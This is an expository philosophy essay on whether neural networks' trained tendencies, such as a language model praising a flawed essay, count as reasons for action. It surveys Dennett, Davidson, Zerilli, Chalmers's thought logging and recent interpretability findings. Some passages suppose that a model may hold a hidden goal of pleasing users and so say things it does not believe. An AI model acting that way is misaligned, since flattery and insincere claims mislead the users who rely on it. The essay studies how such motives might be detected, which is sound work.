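# Reading the learned tendencies of neural networks as reasons for action

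## Learned dispositions, reasons for action, and why weights do not show them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. Training leaves the network with stable tendencies. For example, a language model, a network that produces text, may apologise whenever a user complains or praise any writing it receives. People readily explain such behaviour as they explain one another's, by giving a reason. They might say that the model praised an essay because praise would please the writer. Philosophers of action have worked out in some detail what this kind of explanation claims about a person. It is still disputed whether such an explanation can be true of a neural network or whether the network's output has only causes. Examining the weights does not resolve this dispute, because nobody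 can read them as statements.

### How training produces a disposition

A network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A language model turns a text into numbers, sends them through its layers, and produces a probability for every word that might come next.

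Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The training procedure gives the network a passage and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. For every weight, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples to obtain a base model. They then refine the base model by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human judgements.

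Training gives a network a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions currently hold. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a model that has learned to praise essays has that tendency even when nobody is using it. A disposition differs from a stored rule, such as the line of code "if the input is an essay, reply with praise", which a programmer could find, read and delete. Training does not write such a line. It adjusts each weight only according to the effect on the loss, and weights that contribute to praise for essays may also contribute to translating French. A rule may still describe well what the network computes, but researchers have to test that hypothesis.

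*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses a disposition that nobody intended. Developers trained CLIP, an image model, to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet. Researchers later found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this tendency because ordinary test pictures do not meet the condition that triggers it. Researchers explained it by finding neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

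### Why nobody can read the weights

The number of weights is the lesser obstacle to reading them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a deliberately small language model with four layers and about 67 million weights. Someone who read one weight per second without a break would need more than two years to read them all. A model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take about 250 years.

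A worse problem is that no single number means anything on its own. As a network processes an input, its neurons produce numbers called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) holds that the weights contain a system's standing attitudes and the activations contain those active at the moment. But the same neuron often responds to quite unrelated properties of the input, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, so we can't count on finding one neuron that stands for "essay" and another that stands for "flattery".

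OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes ordinary networks in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many functions. A widely held explanation is the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that is, to a particular proportion among the activations of many neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, so the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Suppose, for example, that two neurons represent three concepts, with "essay" as the direction (1, 0), "poem" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "letter" as (−0.5, −0.87). "Poem" then involves both neurons, while the first neuron serves all three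 concepts, and an activation of −0.5 on it fits a poem and a letter equally well. Two neurons are too few for the three directions to be nearly at right angles, but real layers have hundreds or thousands. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) treats superposition as only one possible cause of neurons having many functions.

Weights are less directly tied to meaning than activations are. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) write in *Weights Read and Write Features* that activations represent information, while weights read, transform and write it. We can therefore know what a weight contributes only if we know what the activations that reach it represent and what later layers do with the result.

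Researchers have recently made part of this legible. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of their small model into sums of simple pieces, *W* ≈ Σ *u*·*v*ᵀ. Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations, *v*, and writes its output along *u*. They optimised the split so that as few pieces as possible would matter for any one input. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces stayed in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many pieces respond to coherent categories of input. For example, two of them together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team could also rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. Yet when they kept only the pieces their method marked as needed, the model predicted text no better than the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, so the description misses a good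 deal of what the network does. Cao and colleagues have applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and recovered the mechanism it uses to complete a sentence about two people with the right name.

These are real advances in reading weights. They yield causal claims about components, of the form "this component reads direction A and writes direction B." Someone with a complete list of such claims would still have to ask whether together they amount to the network praising an essay *in order to please*.

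### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" covers three different things. *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (Alvarez, 2016) gives an everyday example in which Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The fact that there is a lecture is a normative reason for her to go, because it counts in favour of going whether or not she acts on it. It is also her motivating reason, the consideration for which, from her point of view, she acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, such as the fact that Ada knew about the lecture. In the broadest sense, the purely causal fact that her alarm clock rang is also an explanatory reason.

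Now suppose the college cancels the lecture and Ada doesn't hear about it. Nothing favours the trip any longer, but she still sets out to attend the lecture. Her belief that it will take place explains why she goes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a motivating reason is a mental state, such as Ada's belief that there is a lecture, or a fact, such as the fact that there is a lecture. The mental-state view was dominant until around 2000 and is now a minority view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), partly because people deliberating usually think about the world, not their beliefs about it.

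Explanatory reasons are easy to find. A vase's fragility explains why it broke, but it gave the vase no reason to break. In the same way, a model's learned tendency to praise essays explains why it praises them, and no party to the debate needs to deny this. The contested claim is that a network can also have motivating reasons.

### The flawed essay

Suppose a user asks a language model for its opinion of an essay arguing for free public transport. The essay's figures contradict its main claim, and its conclusion only repeats the opening, but the model replies that the essay is insightful and well argued. There are at least four competing explanations for this reply.

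- The model takes the essay to be good. Its reason is that the essay is well argued, and its error resembles Ada's about the cancelled lecture.
- The model aims to please. Its reason is that praise will please this user, whatever the essay is like.
- The model aims to encourage. Its reason is that praise will keep the user writing, and that people who keep writing improve.
- The model has only learned that praise follows essays. The arrival of an essay sets off praise as a tap below the knee sets off a kick, and there is no consideration for which the model acts.

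Identifying a motivating reason does not mean approving of it. On all of these accounts, the faults in the essay are a normative reason to criticise it, and the user's pleasure may be a poor reason to keep quiet about them.

The history of training does not show which account is correct either. Human raters comparing pairs of replies to essays might tend to prefer the warmer one, some because they thought the essays were good, some because they liked the tone, and some because they wanted to be kind to beginners. The training signal would contain only which reply they preferred. It would strengthen any tendency that produced warm replies, so all four accounts fit the same training record.

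### What the claim "it acted for reason R" commits one to

To say that a system acted for a reason R is to claim three things beyond R's coming before the action. The action would change if the system stopped taking R to hold (the counterfactual condition), R serves as a consideration in favour of the action and not only as a trigger (the favouring condition), and the same R helps to explain other actions (the generality condition).

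The counterfactual condition concerns what the system takes to be true. Ada would have stayed at home if she had believed the lecture was off, but its actual cancellation made no difference because she never heard about it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes the point with Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed her unfaithful. Similarly, a model that praised the essay because it took it to be good should praise it less once it registers that the figures contradict the claim, while a model that praised it to please the user should praise less when the user plainly dislikes compliments.

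*Against Coercion* (2026) borrows a lenient standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. The paper says that current language models arguably show some responsiveness already. If the standard required only a change in behaviour, a thermostat would meet it by switching the heating off when its sensor reads warm. Whether a system meets the standard therefore depends on whether it can recognise a reason, which is part of the favouring condition.

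The counterfactual condition can also fail when someone did act for the reason being tested, because another reason was enough by itself. A person may vacuum early both because the rest of the day is full and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If the neighbour moves out, the person will still vacuum early, even though annoying him was one of the reasons. A fair test of one reason therefore has to remove any others that would have been enough by themselves.

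A well-known example from Warren Quinn shows why the favouring condition is needed. A man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, seeing nothing in favour of doing so. His behaviour is regular and has a cause, but he does not seem to act for a reason. Even a belief and a desire that favour an action can cause it in the wrong way. Bill Brewer discusses a climber who is tired of holding another man's weight and thinks that she may fall unless she lets go. This belief and desire cause her to release him, but they are not her reasons for doing so if, for example, the thought unnerved her so much that her grip failed. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, therefore holds that a person acts for R when she represents R as a normative reason for the action and that representation explains the action "in the right way".

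*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that language models meet any such requirement, because they select outputs by likelihood or by some external score and do not evaluate reasons as reasons. This objection is strong only if selecting by likelihood rules out evaluating reasons, and it is unclear that it does. A process that selects likely words might still include a step that weighs a consideration.

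Philosophers also disagree about how much the condition should demand. Some hold that animals and young children act for reasons although they lack the concepts to think of an action as good, and it would be strange to hold machines to a test that young children fail. On a modest reading, R must bear on the action by way of some end or standard, but the agent needs no concept of a reason. One sign that R bears on the action in this way is that other considerations can outweigh it. For example, we have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but that reason may be outweighed if the joke will embarrass someone. Similarly, if the prospect of pleasing the user favours praising an essay, it should compete with the prospect that the user will submit the essay tomorrow and fail. Competition of this kind is evidence but not proof, because a network could also learn triggers that inhibit one another.

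The generality condition comes from an argument by Gareth Evans that *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out. A rat avoids a food that has made it ill. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to this description, because the rat only shuns the food. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief in indefinitely many projects, depending on what else she believes and wants. She may keep the substance away from her family, give it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. Wright allows that there would be some incentive to explain the rat's behaviour by beliefs and desires if it moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

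If a model's tendency to praise essays has no other effect on what it does, the model is in the same position as the rat. If it praises an essay because it believes the essay is good, it should also give it a high mark, choose it over a weaker one and advise the user to submit it. If it praises the essay because it aims to please the user, it should also try to please users who ask about business plans or holiday photographs, and sometimes do so by means other than praise.

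Even if all this behaviour had a common cause, that would not show that the network had a common reason for it. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred simple sentences. A speaker's understanding might consist of a hundred separate dispositions, or it might come from twenty underlying states, one for each word. The second account would be favoured if speakers could understand new sentences made of words they had already met, and if speakers who lost one sentence tended to lose others that shared a word with it. Researchers can look for both patterns in a network, for instance by training away its praise for essays and checking whether its praise for business plans weakens too. Wright objected that such evidence shows only that one state helps cause many responses, which gives no ground for describing the state by a meaning. The same objection applies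 to a state that causes many flattering replies.

The contrast between a disposition and a reason is also less sharp than the rat example suggests. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out dispositionalism, the view that believing or desiring something is just having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to do what would normally produce it if her beliefs were true. A dispositionalist can accept everything Evans says about the rat. On this view, the rat has only one disposition, while a believer has a large, connected set of them. A network would therefore have beliefs and desires if its learned tendencies were rich enough and connected in the right way.

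## The view that reasons are patterns in behaviour

If believing and desiring just consist in having a large, connected set of dispositions, we can find out what a network believes from what it does, and would do, in many different situations, without reading its weights. On this view, the model praised the flawed essay in order to please the user if treating it as wanting to please predicts its behaviour well and makes more sense of that behaviour than other descriptions do.

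### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (1981), by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the classic statement of this view. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. This works for anything in principle, but it is too slow for most machines and animals. From the design stance, one ignores the material and relies on what the thing is for. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

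Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. Someone could predict its next move by following the electrons through its circuits or working through millions of lines of code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. They can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect one of the top four or so. The same assumption lets them explain the move afterwards by saying, for example, that the computer moved its knight because that was the best move available.

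Dennett argues that predicting what people will do from their beliefs relies on a real regularity that the physical description leaves out, and is not just a shortcut for people who cannot do the physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every physical event on Earth but have never thought of people as having beliefs. An Earthling hears a woman on the telephone tell the caller, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the movements of countless particles, and finds the Earthling's success miraculous. The caller could have taken another road or bought the wine at another shop and still have arrived with a bottle, but the Martian's calculation of the one route he takes does not reveal this.

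Dennett thus takes a position on belief between realism and interpretationism. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside a person, and observers can make good guesses about it. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, which depends largely on who is judging. Dennett holds that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, but people can find them only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm them only by that stance's success.

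Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is useful only if it predicts or explains more than a simpler description does. This condition addresses the worry that the stance is too easy to adopt. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there, but Dennett answers that this adds nothing to what anyone could already predict about a lectern. The simpler description of the essay model is that it praises essays, so the claim that it wants to please has to predict more than praise for essays.

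### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, reached a similar view by asking how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it starts to rain. The sentence probably means that it is raining, but only if she believes it is. If she mistook the rain for falling ash, the sentence might be about ash. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Davidson's conclusion that the interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings at the same time. To begin, the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is rational, so that most of her beliefs are true and fit together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes.

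The assumption of rationality helps with the favouring condition because an interpreter who notices that praise follows essays also looks for beliefs and wants in light of which the praise was worth giving. She will find no such beliefs or wants in Quinn's man with the radio unless something else he does suggests that he likes music or wants the news.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), however, Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. He concluded that the reason she acted on must also be a cause of her action. Interpretation may therefore show what a system believes and wants without showing which of those beliefs and desires it acted on.

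### Holding machines to the human standard

In *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2020), Zerilli uses the intentional stance to defend brief explanations of networks' decisions. He has in mind networks that help to make decisions such as whether to release a prisoner on parole. He asks what kind of explanation would let the prisoner judge whether the decision was justified.

Zerilli starts from how people treat human decisions. A judge who passes a lenient sentence might explain that she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. People don't ask for a scan of her brain, even though her neurons produced the decision. If a machine takes over a person's job, Zerilli argues, it should normally meet the same standard as the person. He adds that brains and large networks are both hard to understand because so many processes act at once that no description of the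 whole is much simpler than the whole itself.

On this view, explanations by beliefs and desires are good in their own right, not only because people are used to them. They are short enough to understand. A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members, but residents learn more from hearing that the council wants to protect local recreation areas and believes the ban is necessary. We can also check such explanations by making predictions from them. If those considerations really moved the council, residents who know them should be able to predict its votes on similar proposals much better than by chance. Prediction alone is not enough, because a perfect simulation of a person would predict what she does without helping anyone understand why.

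Zerilli then has to identify what in a network could serve as beliefs and desires. He discusses a network that takes in 80 facts about an offender and classifies the offender as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Its beliefs are those facts together with the generalisations it learned in training. One generalisation might be that offenders over 21 are high-risk if their offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. If this were the network's only rule, anyone who knew it could predict that the network would classify an 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 as low-risk. The network's desire is to assign a risk score. Zerilli admits that this is trivial but argues that it still matters for prediction. We cannot predict what a parole officer will do from her beliefs about reoffending unless we also know that she is trying to assess the risk accurately.

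Finally, he points out that engineers can already produce such explanations. A method called LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's output. Its inventors applied it to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that the network relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow. Zerilli states this explanation as the belief that snow indicates a wolf and that this picture contains snow. This is a bad reason, and people can reject it without knowing anything more about the network.

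Zerilli does not think brief explanations are always enough. If an explanation fails to predict what the system does, people need to look further into the system's design. They may also need to do so when the system is so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision, or when engineers have to repair or improve it. Reasons that nobody knows how to assess are harder to deal with. For example, a system might find that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. This seems absurd to anyone who doesn't know that hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. If nobody can supply such background knowledge, even a detailed account of the system may not show whether its reason is good.

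This argument supports a weaker claim than the view that reasons are patterns in behaviour. Zerilli is concerned with whether people can assess a decision, and he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs, only that something plays the same role when we interpret them. In one of his examples, a risk model uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, but has no information about race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. It may well help someone looking for discrimination, but the model cannot be acting on race. An explanation can therefore predict a system's behaviour well without identifying its reason, and several different reasons can fit the same behaviour.

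Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives. This is reasonable for a network that only outputs a risk score, but less so for a language model, which can output a reason that played no part in producing its answer.

### When a person has to answer for the decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue from the needs of the person who works with such a system. They want to avoid responsibility gaps, where a machine's decision wrongs someone and nobody can fairly be blamed. Leaving the final decision to a person may not close such a gap, because people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbour through a freak fault is responsible for turning on the light but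 not for the electrocution. Similarly, a manager who follows a recommendation with no sign that it is biased knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but not that he is discriminating against her.

Their main example concerns Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black woman who has applied for a management job. Herbert ranks April among the three best candidates because of her work experience, her grades from Yale, her knowledge of a foreign language and her time abroad. The company's system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice between trusting the system and trusting himself will be arbitrary. Past results might help, but the system's record may be no better than his own, and it is hard to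 tell who is good at picking managers. Without explanations, the system is of little use to Herbert when its ranking matches his. When its ranking differs and his own reasons are not conclusive, he no longer knows whether he is wronging April or harming his company.

Herbert needs to know the system's reasons to find out where he and the system differ. They may differ about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or they may agree on the facts but differ about what those facts count for. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour and treats the bribe as evidence of bad character. Herbert, who has few scruples, also discounts the degree but counts the bribe in April's favour, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

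Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still does not know whether the bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her, was itself a reason against hiring her, or both. Knowing what would have changed the output is not enough to identify the role a consideration played, so Baum and colleagues want explanations to state that role and how much weight the consideration had.

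Baum and colleagues loosen the idea of a motivating reason so that it can apply to AI systems. On their account, a system can treat a consideration as favouring an action without being aware of it, as long as the information plays the right part in producing the output. Where engineers can find no reasoning inside a system, they suggest interpreting its behaviour from outside. One way is to build a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar inputs and infer the reasons from that. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that current methods provide reasons at all.

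Herbert's need for reasons does not show that the system has any. If the simpler system gives the same recommendations but weighs the bribe differently, Herbert will be arguing with the simpler system's reasons. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) also casts doubt on whether he needs the system to have reasons. It argues that people must be able to explain decisions, but that they can do so even with the support of an opaque system, provided that it does not reduce them to checking its outputs. For example, Herbert might use a system only to gather facts about applicants, and weigh those facts himself.

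Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, offer a more direct argument from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. The earlier paper suggests that this might matter because a system that gives good recommendations in a wide range of situations is responding to facts that favour what it recommends, so its success is not luck. This is a better argument for attributing reasons than Herbert's predicament is, but a thermostat also works well. A system's success would suggest something like reasoning only if the system responded to many considerations and to how they bear on one another.

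### Do AI agents have the right dispositions?

The systems in these examples produce scores and recommendations. *AI Wellbeing* considers more capable programs called language agents, which combine a language model with a memory, goals and a routine for making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, each inhabitant is a language agent that stores its observations as sentences in a file. The language model selects the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. Researchers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

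According to a dispositional theory, this agent wanted a party because it was disposed to bring one about. Dennett's test gives the same result, since the conversations the agent held that day have little in common apart from the party. Some dispositionalists, such as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, include dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. On his view, a system that behaved and reasoned like a believer but experienced nothing would be a borderline case. *AI Wellbeing* replies that most theories of belief and desire do not require consciousness.

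The party example is of limited help in understanding learned tendencies, because people wrote the agent's goal in plain English in its description. Training gave the language model only the skill to pursue that goal, whereas the tendency to praise essays comes from training.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are more cautious, although Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Wellbeing*. They ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representation, arguing that language models meet the conditions set by leading theories, such as that internal states carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour and mirror the structure of what they represent. One of their main examples is a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Those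 researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

A system could represent the world in this way and still behave too erratically to count as wanting anything. There is some evidence that language models do pursue goals. Coding agents divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to correct it. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. The user supplies the goal. Each session starts with an empty memory, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs.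 And its behaviour depends on several kinds of training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

Having a goal that comes from someone else need not stop an agent from acting for reasons, since employees act for reasons when they carry out instructions. A person who forgot everything overnight could still act for reasons during the day, and agents like those in Smallville do keep their memories. The mixture of influences is a more serious problem because there may be no single set of wants that explains what the agent does.

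Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as using various means to reach one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the outputs. The model would then sometimes say things it does not believe, as people do when they want everyone to like them.

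If every change in behaviour can count as a change of agent, interpreters can explain away any irregularity, and the goals they attribute will predict little beyond the current conversation. Those goals would also belong to the separate agents, not to the trained model they share. The idea of a hidden goal is easier to test, because a model that praises essays to please people should not change its verdict when the request is reworded in irrelevant ways. Goldstein and Levinstein propose similar research on games, to test whether a model keeps its strategy when the prompt changes. For now, they consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act.

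### Trained sensitivity without rules

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979), an essay on Aristotle's idea of virtue, gives grounds for thinking that a system can respond to reasons without following rules that someone could write down. If so, the lack of readable rules in a network's weights does not count against its having reasons. McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. She might notice that a friend is laughing to hide embarrassment and see this as a reason to change the subject. She acquired this sensitivity through her upbringing, and it works more like perception than like deduction from principles. If she tried to turn it into a set of rules, there would always be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. McDowell denies that this makes her conduct less rational. He draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of number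 series, in which even someone who keeps adding two relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

Neural networks also acquire their tendencies from examples rather than stated rules. McDowell's argument removes an objection to calling those tendencies responses to reasons, but it is not evidence that they are, since a jumble of unrelated reflexes would be just as hard to reduce to rules. The kind person differs from the jumble because people who share her concerns can see the point of what she does, even in situations new to her and to them.

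Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, proposes to build machines whose virtues are dispositions in neural networks. He considers the objection that a computer cannot be virtuous because computers follow rules and virtuous people do not. He replies that a single neuron also follows a simple rule, firing only when its input passes a threshold, but the brain as a whole does not follow rules in the same way.

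In the simplest version of his design, each virtue is one artificial neuron, which outputs 1 if *w* · *x* + *b* > 0, where *x* describes the situation, *w* is a weight and *b* is another adjustable number. When someone is in danger, an agent with a positive weight for courage tries to help even at some risk to itself. More complex versions use a network for each virtue, another to classify the situation and determine which virtue it calls for, and another to classify the outcome. The agent then strengthens or weakens its tendencies according to whether the outcome served a goal its designers chose, such as earning praise and avoiding blame.

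Stenseke writes that an artificial lifeguard of this kind would save a swimmer because it is courageous, not because it had deliberated about alternatives. That description is generous, since the lifeguard is a single neuron and "courage" is the designer's name for one number. A device that only switches between helping and not helping has little more claim to a reason than the rat that avoids poisoned food. A larger network that took risks for others in many unfamiliar situations would have a better claim.

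Larger networks are also harder to explain, which Stenseke considers a critical problem for his proposal. He warns that an agent with very large networks could be as opaque as the human brain. In the worst case, it might behave immorally and nobody could understand why. He thinks researchers can approach the problem carefully but is unsure whether they can ever solve it completely. This worry is hard to reconcile with the view that reasons are only patterns in behaviour. If that view were right, observing the agent in enough situations would reveal why it acted, however opaque its networks were.

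## The view that reasons are states inside the network

If an agent's reasons are states inside it, its opacity matters a great deal. On this view, the model praised the flawed essay in order to please the user only if something in the network worked as a goal of pleasing the user and helped to produce the praise. The model's behaviour is only evidence of its reasons, and two models that behave alike may act for different reasons.

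Chalmers has set out a research programme, propositional interpretability, for finding such states. It explains an AI system's behaviour in terms of its propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs, desires and intentions that are directed at a proposition, for example believing that it is raining.

### Why active concepts are not enough

Researchers are fairly good at finding which concepts are active in a network, but Chalmers argues that this leaves out too much. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An interpreter therefore needs to know the whole proposition.

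The interpreter also needs to know what attitude the network takes toward a proposition. A bank's network might represent the proposition that members of a certain group are often refused loans. This may be a true belief, and even useful to anyone trying to make lending fairer, but if it is a goal, the network will try to bring it about. It could also be a supposition, which the network uses only to work out what would follow. In the essay case, the model may only be predicting that praise will please the user. Pleasing the user is the model's reason only if it is also the model's goal.

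### Solving for Karl

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had set his interpreter the same task with only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's interpreter may also look inside Karl's head.

Lewis did not think anyone could carry out this task in practice, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Chalmers points out that we know far more about neural networks. Researchers can record a network's weights and activations and find out what it would do under different conditions. They can then try to work out the network's attitudes from these computational facts and relevant facts about its surroundings.

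His aim is thought logging, which means building a second system that lists the first one's attitudes as they change. In his example, the first system is playing chess. The log starts with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, held with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. It then lists the goal of making that move and the move itself.

Dennett would attribute the same thoughts to a chess computer because they predict its moves. A thought log has to come from the computer's internal workings, so it could show that an interpretation is wrong even if it predicts the moves well.

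An ideal log would also include what Chalmers calls reason logging, which links two attitudes whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming the later one. In the chess log, links would run from the goal of winning and the judgement about f8 to the goal of moving the queen. These links would record the kind of causal connection that Davidson thought necessary for acting on a reason. If the computer also had the goal of finishing quickly, and the queen move served that goal too, the links would show which goal had led to the move. Mechanism logging would also record which parts of the network were responsible for each attitude.

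A log of this kind would largely settle why the model praised the flawed essay. If the model judged the essay to be good, the log would contain that judgement and a link from it to the praise. If the model aimed to please the user, the log would contain that goal and a judgement that praise would achieve it. If the praise was only a triggered response, the log would show the essay arriving and then the praise, with no goal or judgement linking them.

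No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless other claims of that form. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only those that match a search.

### What makes a state about one thing rather than another

To write such a log, researchers need to know what makes an internal state a judgement about chess. Chalmers finds two principles behind most philosophical theories of representation. According to the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about. For example, some neurons in the brain represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are in view. According to the use principle, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. If boosting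 a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the state represents cats.

The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, show how to test both principles with one example. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a language model has to choose "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose we think a certain pattern of activations represents whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for information, we train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only those activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information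 is there, but the model may not be using it. To test for use, we erase the information about number, leave the rest intact, and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

To be like a belief, a state that passes both tests must also be able to be false. Ada set out for a cancelled lecture because she wrongly believed that it would take place. On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. On this theory, the state would mean "fly or bee", and the frog would never make a mistake. The usual solution is to say that a state represents what evolution or, in a network, training gave it the function of detecting.

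Researchers can look for mistakes caused by misrepresentation. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe reads the model's internal state as "plural", and changing that state to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably went wrong because it misrepresented the subject.

However, the appeal to function is inconclusive for the flawed essay. Suppose researchers find a state that is active for this essay and leads to praise. If training favoured that state because it tracked good essays, the model has misjudged this one. But training might instead have favoured it because it tracked essays that human raters liked, and then the model may not have misjudged anything.

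### What current methods can read

Chalmers assesses four methods by how much they could contribute to a thought log. One of them, causal tracing, is used to find where a network stores a fact. In the best-known study, researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the output was no longer "Paris", and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. The activations in a certain middle layer mattered most, apart from those just before the output.

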